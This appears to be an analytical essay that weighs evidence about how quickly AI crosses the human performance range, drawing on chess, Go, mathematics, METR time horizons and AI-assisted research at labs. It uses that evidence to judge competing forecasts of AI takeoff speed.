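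The line has no units or dates, so it is a forecast only if distance along it represents how long AI takes to cover it. Many readers took it that way, and Scott Alexander spelled out that reading in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). In his example, if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

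Evolution's timetable leads to much the same answer. Einstein and his neighbours lived at the same time, so the evolutionary interval between them is zero. Dividing that by Moravec's 10 million still gives zero, so AI should cross the human range in no time. This is a useful test of the inference from evolution because we often know both when AI entered the human range and when it passed the top.

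### Half a century of chess

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published the main counter-evidence in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (January 2015). She pointed out that chess programs had spent about four decades beating steadily better players before one beat Kasparov. Her group later measured how long AI took to cross the human range on each of several tasks.

For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. A program was playing at about 800 in 1957. In 2006, 49 years later, a program called Rybka reached 2902, the first time a machine was rated above every human. The crossing would take 40 years if it ended with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov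 in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. The 1957 rating is the least reliable of these figures because it comes from an unsourced chart in one of Moravec's books.

Programs improved at nearly the same pace after they passed the best humans. Their ratings rose about 43 points a year as they climbed to that level and about 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program was rated 3558.

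AI took over 30 years to cross the human range in Go. For the early programs, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on a programmer's informed guesses, which suggest that programs were already better than beginners by 1987. The crossing ended in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Most of the final progress was sudden. As Alexander recalls, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

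*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that the crossing took about 20 years. People who write StarCraft programs told AI Impacts that a program could probably beat a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. He had finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the estimate doesn't extend to the best human players. The comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

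The exception is ImageNet, the standard set of photographs that AlexNet became known for classifying. Few people classify these photographs as a hobby, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five beginners, made up of the researchers and a few friends. Their median score was 81 percent, or 19 percent errors. The top of the range was one trained person with an error rate of 5.1 percent. AlexNet beat the beginners in 2012, with 15.3 percent errors, and another network beat the trained person in 2015, with about 4.5 percent.

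The table also includes draughts, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and a simple form of poker, from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later independent project.

| Task | AI enters the human range | AI reaches the top | Years | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | No source for the early rating |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Start could be up to five years later |
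| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | Start is an informed guess |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 | Ends at professional level |
| Limit poker | 1997 | 2015 | 18 | Starts above the average player |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Six people set the human levels |

ImageNet is also the only row that resembles Yudkowsky's diagram. Image classifiers spent at least 14 years below beginner level and then crossed the human range in 3. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, so chess computers spent no measurable time below the human range. They then took half a century to cross it.

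### Why games may mislead

Five of the six rows are games. Grace acknowledged that chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions. A reader of Alexander's essay noted that people tend to hold contests between computers and humans only where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Arithmetic is also missing, because AI Impacts had not studied it closely enough to include it, though calculators overtook everybody almost as soon as they existed. Leaving out such fast crossings makes the average crossing look longer than it is.

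Grace gave another reason why general AI might be faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. She estimated very roughly that human players would gain about 300 points from a doubling of brain size, by combining the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence with a guess at how much intelligence helps in chess. If AI improved that steeply with size, it would cross the range with a fifth to a tenth as many doublings, and the 49 years that chess took would shrink to between 5 and 10. The calculation wrongly attributes all progress in chess to hardware, but it shows how a different kind of program could easily cross the range in years rather than decades.

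Outside games, AI was also slow to cross the human range in at least one medical task, diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye that doctors identify from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists, who caught 82 percent of cases on average and correctly cleared 95 percent of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 caught 88.4 percent and cleared 83.5 percent. Google's program matched the specialists in late 2016, catching 97.5 percent and clearing 93.4 percent. Johnson estimates that the crossing took about ten years, but those dates are 20 years apart, and they cover only the final improvement from slightly below specialist level to specialist level.

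### Why similar brains can perform so differently

The measurements are puzzling because Yudkowsky is right that human brains are nearly identical in design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests harmful mutations as an explanation. Every generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes them only slowly. By a textbook approximation, a harmful mutation's frequency settles at about its mutation rate divided by the fraction by which one copy reduces a carrier's number of offspring. A mutation that appears once in 100,000 gene copies and reduces a carrier's offspring by 1 percent will end up in about one copy in 1,000. Since a great many genes affect the brain, everyone carries a different set of mildly harmful mutations.

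Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of a brain-dead patient, whose brain may have almost the same structure as a healthy one. Nobody would conclude that an AI at the patient's level is nearly at the level of a living person.

This removes the anatomical support for Yudkowsky's diagram, but it doesn't show that the human range is hard for engineers to cross. If mutations would make people vary in intelligence no matter how hard intelligence is to improve, then the variation is little evidence of whether improving it is hard or easy. AI Impacts draws this conclusion itself. Its evidence that the range is wide comes from differences in performance. The best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least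 productive, and in one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing while somebody scored 100.

### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he read Grace's data, and in his essay he considers several ways both could be right. He accepted the point about mutations but thought it didn't explain the main mystery, because a mouse must still be much further from the average person than the average person is from Einstein.

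Alexander suggested that human brains may be so specialised for other things that they play chess very inefficiently. He imagined a girl with an expensive gaming computer that is locked to run only *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of *Minecraft* blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be using the brain just as indirectly, while a master has found a way to use much more of its power. The worst human players would then be close to the worst possible, which fits the fact that chess programs spent no time below the human range. But driving uses skills that evolved long ago, such as recognising and avoiding objects, and Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had also stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

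He also considered that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so fall in the human range on average, but he found it suspicious that the average should fall there so often. A later commenter on Yudkowsky's claim gave a good explanation. A weak program's results depend on its strengths, because they let it win at all. As it nears the top, its results depend more on its weaknesses, because strong opponents find them. Progress through the human range therefore looks slow even if every ability improves quickly. Chess programs, for example, were superhuman at short tactics long before they could beat the best players overall.

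Alexander's boldest suggestion was that the diagram is wrong and people differ enormously in intelligence. On an invented "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that gained points at a steady rate and took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need another 45 to reach Einstein's. He thought this explanation fitted the data best, but it alarmed him, because if evolution produced such a large range so quickly, intelligence must be easy to increase once a brain has the right design, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

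### Ratios and differences

To check whether real animals are spaced like that, Alexander used the encephalization quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body. It is 0.5 for a mouse, 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.5 for a human.

| Gap | By division | By subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 5 times | 2 |
| Chimpanzee to human | 3 times | 5 |

The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human when measured as a ratio, but smaller when measured as a difference. Alexander didn't know which measure to use. Neuron counts have the same problem. A chimpanzee has about 390 times as many neurons as a mouse, while a human has only 3 times as many as a chimpanzee. But a chimpanzee has only 28 billion more neurons than a mouse, while a human has about 58 billion more than a chimpanzee.

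Whether a forecast should compare the gaps by division or subtraction depends on how AI improves. If it improves by a fixed percentage each year, division is right, and on Alexander's figures the mouse-to-chimpanzee gap takes about one and a half times as long to cross as the chimpanzee-to-human gap. If it improves by a fixed amount each year, subtraction is right, and the chimpanzee-to-human gap takes two and a half times as long as the mouse-to-chimpanzee gap. Training compute clearly grows by percentages, but nobody knows whether ability does, because there is no agreed unit for it.

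The same ambiguity affects differences between people. In a sample of 46 men that Alexander cites, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. A chimpanzee's brain is 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, so the smallest human brain in the sample was 550 to 775 larger. Alexander calls the two gaps about the same. As ratios, they aren't close, because the largest human brain was 1.4 times the size of the smallest, while the smallest was at least twice the size of a chimpanzee's.

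One experiment measured learning instead of brain size, by counting the trials subjects needed to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760 and the best humans 138. The range from children to the best humans is wider than the gap between chimpanzees and children, both as a difference (622 trials against 550) and as a ratio (5.5 against 1.7). Small children are a poor stand-in for the weakest adults, so the adult range is probably narrower, but this evidence seems to support Hofstadter's objection better than anatomy does.

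### Yudkowsky's revision

After GPT-4 became available, Yudkowsky told an interviewer that AI was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart with the tiny gap had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky answered, "I agree that I underestimated this distance", and partly blamed youthful idealism.

He also defended himself in his reply, writing that the crossing was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. By the same measure, chess took 65 percent. He added that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject, probably the one with Christiano about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also thought AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. That doesn't fit well with a five-year crossing, which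 must have begun around 2020, with GPT-3, to have lasted five years by 2025.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had nothing to retract, because the essay's main point was how much room there is *above* Einstein. He replied that he had meant the time between the two levels, and that he had been wrong about that. He didn't withdraw his claim about the room above Einstein.

Another reader had already tried to test the diagram after GPT-4 came out. If GPT-2 was roughly at chimpanzee level in 2019 and GPT-4 was above the village idiot in 2023, the large gap had taken four years, and the tiny gap from village idiot to Einstein should have taken less than one, but no AI reached Einstein's level in 2024. The test is a bit unfair, because GPT-2 had none of a chimpanzee's physical or social skills, but it is one of the few attempts to get a testable number from the diagram.

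### Human text and broad knowledge

Yudkowsky's critics take the slow crossing as proof that the human range is wide. Others think the crossing was slow because of how companies build language models. On one account, the models quickly reached ordinary human level by imitating ordinary human writing, which is plentiful on the internet. Going further was harder because there is far less expert writing, and little of it shows how the experts were thinking. AI that learned some other way might not slow down at that level.

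If AI progress comes from imitating human text, it should slow once models have absorbed the available text. But METR found that the length of software tasks models can complete grew faster after 2024. Reinforcement learning had begun to replace imitation by then, which could explain why progress didn't slow, but it also means that imitation explains at most the progress of earlier years.

The other account is that models make up for weaker reasoning with knowledge. A model that has read far more than any person can match people who reason better, by recalling methods those people would have to invent. Adding knowledge improves performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so models take years to cross a gap that a better reasoner might cross quickly. This account is supported by the fact that people still learn from much less data. A person, for example, improves far more from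 1,000 games of chess than a program does. But the networks that play games are perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a human brain, and researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer games, because a computer can play millions against itself for almost nothing.

If either account is right, the diagram could still hold for a different kind of AI. But existing AI would provide no evidence for it, and forecasters could not use it until someone had built that different kind.

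### Mathematics from 2019 to 2026

Mathematics gives the best record for general-purpose models, because it runs without a break from school exercises to problems that nobody has solved.

In 2019 a DeepMind neural network answered 14 of 40 questions from British school exams for 16-year-olds, about an E grade. In 2021 researchers released MATH, a set of school competition problems, and also tested people on it. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90 percent. That year's language models scored below 7 percent. Google's Minerva outscored the student in June 2022, and o1 outscored the medallist in September 2024.

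The progress was uneven. Only a few years ago, people mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the world's best school pupils.

Research mathematics followed within a year. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics* (2026) dates the change to about the middle of May 2026. That month, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős and concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. At the start of August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary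 Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to Erdős's questions as AI's greatest successes in mathematics. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

| Date | Result | Nearest human level |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 of 40 school exam questions | Weak 16-year-old |
| June 2022 | 50% on MATH | Above a doctoral student in another field |
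| September 2024 | About 95% on MATH | Above an olympiad gold medallist on the same test |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | Best school pupils |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture | Research mathematician |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | Best living mathematicians |
| October 2026 | 706 results released at once | No single person |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Best mathematicians in history |

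The October release filled 372 papers (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working on it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language a computer can check, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

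According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore the joint work of an expert and a model. Months earlier, another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had privately shared a 900-page draft proof written without AI. If his proof holds up, the problem was within reach of an exceptional person, so solving it puts AI near the top of the human range but doesn't show that AI is far beyond it. The October release is better evidence that AI is far beyond that range, because no mathematician could produce hundreds of such results at once.

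### How far this helps each side

If Navier–Stokes marks the top of the human range in mathematics, AI took about seven years to cross the range starting from the school exam, a little over four starting from Minerva, and about two starting from o1, which is arguably where Yudkowsky puts the village idiot. These times are 3 to 9 percent of AI's history, so his revised figure of under 7 percent describes mathematics fairly well, unlike the decades in Grace's table. The crossing was between 7 and 24 times as fast as in chess.

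That was still far too slow to fit the reading in which AI passes Einstein almost at once. Alexander once described a sudden takeoff as an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. Seven years is 84 times as long as that month, and two years is 24 times. Compared by ratio, the crossing time in mathematics is closer to that of chess than to one month if measured from either of the earlier starting points, and about halfway between the two if measured from o1. Yudkowsky was right that the human range is small compared with all the work that came before it, but he was wrong if he expected AI to cross it in days or weeks.

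AI crossed the top of the range fastest. It needed about six years to get from an E grade to olympiad gold but only 14 months to get from there to solving a Millennium problem, although very few gold medallists ever solve anything comparable. Experts had expected this last step to take much longer. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050, and that a panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The speed at the top supports Yudkowsky's side more than the total time does. Open problems exaggerate that speed somewhat, because an AI that is almost good enough to solve one gets no credit.

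AI may also cross the human range unusually quickly in mathematics, because success there can be tested so reliably. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks that could be right, but adds that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Grace made the related point in 2015 that if AI gains many separate skills at different speeds and in different decades, its general ability will rise more slowly than its best skill. In manual work, the best general-purpose models had hardly entered the human range by October 2026.

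## What the pace so far says about takeoff

In mathematics, AI took about seven years to go from scoring poorly on a school exam to solving problems that the best living mathematicians had failed to solve. At the same pace, it would advance about as far again by 2033. That forecast assumes that whatever drove progress up to human level will keep driving it at the same rate beyond. Most disagreements about takeoff are about whether this assumption is true.

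### A fast crossing under three hypotheses

Some forecasters expect AI to keep improving at roughly its past rate as it reaches and passes human level. Yudkowsky expects a jump near human level, like the one he sees between chimpanzees and people. A third possibility is that progress speeds up as AI takes over more of AI research.

Suppose AI crossed the sub-human range quickly, say from insect level to the level of an ordinary person in under 20 years. Steady progress can be slow or fast, so expecting it gives little reason to expect such a quick crossing. A jump near human level is also compatible with either speed. Before the jump, AI systems might stay unimpressive for decades, or more compute might carry them quickly from one animal's level to the next. Someone who thinks small changes to a brain can make a large difference should probably lean towards expecting a quick crossing.

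Acceleration also makes a fast crossing somewhat more likely. AI systems that do research can greatly speed up AI progress only if progress responds strongly to extra research. If it does, progress should already have been quick as companies hired more people and bought more chips.

Bayes' rule turns such judgements into an update. Multiply each starting probability by the chance of the observation under that hypothesis, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100 percent. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

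| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a fast crossing | After a fast crossing | After a slow crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 33% | 40% | 24% | 44% |
| Jump near human level | 33% | 60% | 36% | 30% |
| Acceleration | 33% | 65% | 39% | 26% |

A fast crossing is evidence against steady progress, but it barely separates acceleration from a jump. Those two hypotheses started out equally probable and end up three percentage points apart. Comparing them depends only on the ratio between the chances of a fast crossing under each, and 65% to 60% is a ratio of 1.08. For a fast crossing to favour acceleration by ten to one, it would have to be ten times as likely under acceleration as under a jump. That would be hard to justify, because the two hypotheses differ mainly about what happens later.

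If progress is steady, a fast crossing implies a fast takeoff, because the same pace continues. But on these numbers, a fast crossing also makes steady progress less likely, so extrapolating from it is less reliable.

It isn't clear which column applies. In under eight years, language models went from tasks that take a person two seconds to tasks that take a day, which looks fast. Robots took 16 to 33 years to get from walking like an insect to walking like a mammal, and they still can't match a monkey's hands.

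### People, money and AI researchers

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, and growing budgets paid for the computers. The 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier combines 3.6-fold growth in the size of training runs with a 3.0-fold improvement in algorithms. If training runs stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold gain would take 2.1 years instead of just under one. Progress could therefore slow by half near human level without the remaining problems being any harder. (It would probably slow by more, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.)

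AI researchers could push the other way. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff includes a rough calculation of how much:

1. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years. One doubling then takes 40,000 researcher-years.
2. By the time AI can do their job, the easy improvements will be gone. If doublings are 100 times harder by then, each takes 4 million researcher-years.
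3. A company that trains such an AI with 10³² operations in four months has computers that do about 10²⁵ operations a second. If one copy of the AI needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of those computers can run 100 million copies.
4. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks. Davidson put the first doubling at about a month.

The weak point is the last step, because 100 million researchers would all want to run experiments on the same computers. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem. If *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* the amount of compute for experiments, both relative to today's, and the two have equal weight, then

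research effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*. At very negative values, the scarcer input determines the pace, and extra labour achieves nothing. Davidson used −0.5, based on comparable cases in the economy. The table shows what happens if labour grows while compute stays the same.

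| Research labour | Effort at ρ = 0 | Effort at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 times |

If ρ is −0.5, adding AI researchers without more compute can raise research effort at most fourfold. This limit assumes equal weights, and a smaller weight for compute would raise it. A modest change in ρ makes the difference between an explosion and a useful speed-up, and nobody has measured ρ for research done by AI.

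Data may also run short. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Evolution's timetable can't help settle questions about takeoff. No animal designed its descendants' brains, so the intervals between mouse, monkey and human include no period comparable to AI taking over AI development.

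### Christiano's economic test

Forecasters often mean different things by "slow takeoff", so Christiano proposed a definition based on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because a growing economy that doubles in one year also at least doubles over any four years that include that year.

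World output grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year. Growth of 5, 10, 25 and 40 percent in successive years would achieve this. If output then doubled in the fifth year, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition, although most people who lived through those five years would not call it slow. Christiano expected the whole process to take only a few years. He argued that AI would visibly transform the economy before it became far more capable than people, so a slow takeoff brings large changes sooner than a fast one does.

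World economic growth is still ordinary, so the test has not visibly begun. A four-year period that started in January 2026 could still qualify, but if growth is 3 percent in the first year, it would have to average about 25 percent a year over the next three.

AI companies' revenue might give an early sign of takeoff. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. An industry that makes up a thousandth of the world economy and grows 8-fold a year would reach about 6 percent of today's economy in two years. So AI's effect on world output could stay too small to notice for a long time and then become large quite suddenly.

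But those figures don't show that any company is growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. Revenue also overstates how much AI adds to world output when customers are only replacing something they used to buy.

### Time horizons are doubling faster

METR's time horizon measures ability more directly. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The name is a little misleading, because a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The people METR times are also new to the task, as a new employee would be, so someone who already knew the project might need much less than two hours.

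The time horizon has been doubling faster and faster. The earlier figures below come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the latest from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
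| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

METR changed its tasks between these estimates, but the doubling time seems fairly reliable. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some times are based on only a few attempts and some tasks were failed by everyone who tried them. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

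The same proportional increase in time horizon can be a small or a large step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

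This makes the recent acceleration more impressive. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to about an hour in March 2025, doubling roughly every six months over a stretch that was mostly easy. It has doubled faster since then, even though the stretch has been harder.

These are still mostly tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

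The evolutionary intervals also get shorter towards the present, but this is partly because of which animals people choose. The intervals don't imply a doubling time that we could check against METR's figures.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A shorter doubling time could come from a better training method or a bigger budget, so testing the acceleration hypothesis requires evidence from inside AI companies.

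In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Todd extrapolated the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

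If the quarter of the work that AI leads took no human time and everything else stayed the same, the same staff could finish the whole in 74 percent of the time. That is a speed-up of 1.35 times, far short of doubling. AI can add more than this by helping with work that people lead, or by doing work that nobody would otherwise have done.

METR tried to measure the total effect. Its small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the difference. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the team thought AI might account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so,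 Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help.

This evidence can begin to separate a jump from acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the record of Anthropic's public models fits a single step up in the spring of 2026, with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the company's unreleased models rules out that reading, because they kept improving at the faster rate. Suppose that pattern is three times as likely under acceleration as under a jump. It would then move even odds to three to one, as much as about 14 separate fast crossings would at the ratio of 1.08 from the earlier example. (A jump could still come later, of course.)

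The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Training models to do well on the benchmarks may also have inflated the estimate. Outsiders can't check the best evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team found most informative, as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses. The team also found that AI had not yet carried out any major model-training task on its own.

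Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions people drew from the assessment. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. A doubling of speed while compute grew at its usual rate rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which extra labour is useless. But it is compatible with a hard limit. In the formula above, with ρ at −0.5, doubling research effort takes about six times as much labour, and no amount of labour can raise effort more than fourfold. Davidson still thinks compute could become the bottleneck a little later. Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

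### Google and OpenAI

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, describes a less dramatic pace. According to Decrypt's article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the laboratory attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

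In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Things may have changed since October, or he may have meant that AI speeds up daily work without yet changing the overall trend. Unless Google publishes new measurements, the October finding is the better evidence.

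OpenAI's figures fall in between. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but said that overall progress would probably not speed up as much. In November, the company found that its agents could complete, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models).

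Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Extrapolation from benchmark scores suggests that September's best models should have succeeded 80 percent of the time at 26.7-hour tasks. From actual work, Naam instead estimates about 12 minutes for OpenAI (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes for Google (177 times shorter). He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

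The twelve-minute figure can be compatible with AI completing nearly half of all tasks that last several hours. Real work contains short tasks that AI fails for lack of context and long ones that it finds easy, so its success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Naam's comparison uses models of different ages, and when he matches the models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. These gaps are still very large, which is a good reason not to treat METR's time horizon as a measure of how much research AI can take over.

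These companies all use similar methods to train their systems on data from humans, who share the same evolutionary history. A forecast based on evolutionary intervals would therefore give every company the same pace. It can't explain why one company's progress seems to have doubled in speed while another's has stayed steady, or predict which company's pace the rest will match.

### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

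The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, gives the acceleration hypothesis great weight. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50 percent chance that AI could replace the best AI researchers before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so it depends heavily on the kind of evidence METR found at Anthropic.

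An outside panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming this happens this century.

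Wording and timing explain only part of the gap of about 20 years between the two forecasts. "Every occupation" includes jobs that depend on judgement, trust and knowledge of a particular workplace, where AI is weakest. The panel also answered in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Most of the gap probably reflects different views about bottlenecks and about how far success on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

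If AI development ran 10 million times faster than evolution, the step from chimpanzee to human would take eight months. That doesn't help to choose between 2027 and 2050, because nobody knows when the eight months would begin. Even if AI were at the chimpanzee level today, the estimate would depend on engineers crossing every interval at the same multiple of evolution's speed, and the record of walking, language and mathematics already contradicts that assumption. Human evolution still gives some reason to expect that AI's abilities could spread well beyond the tasks its developers train it on, since our ancestors' brains turned out to be capable of physics. But that argument would be just as strong if the change had taken 20 million years, so it doesn't help to predict how fast AI will improve.
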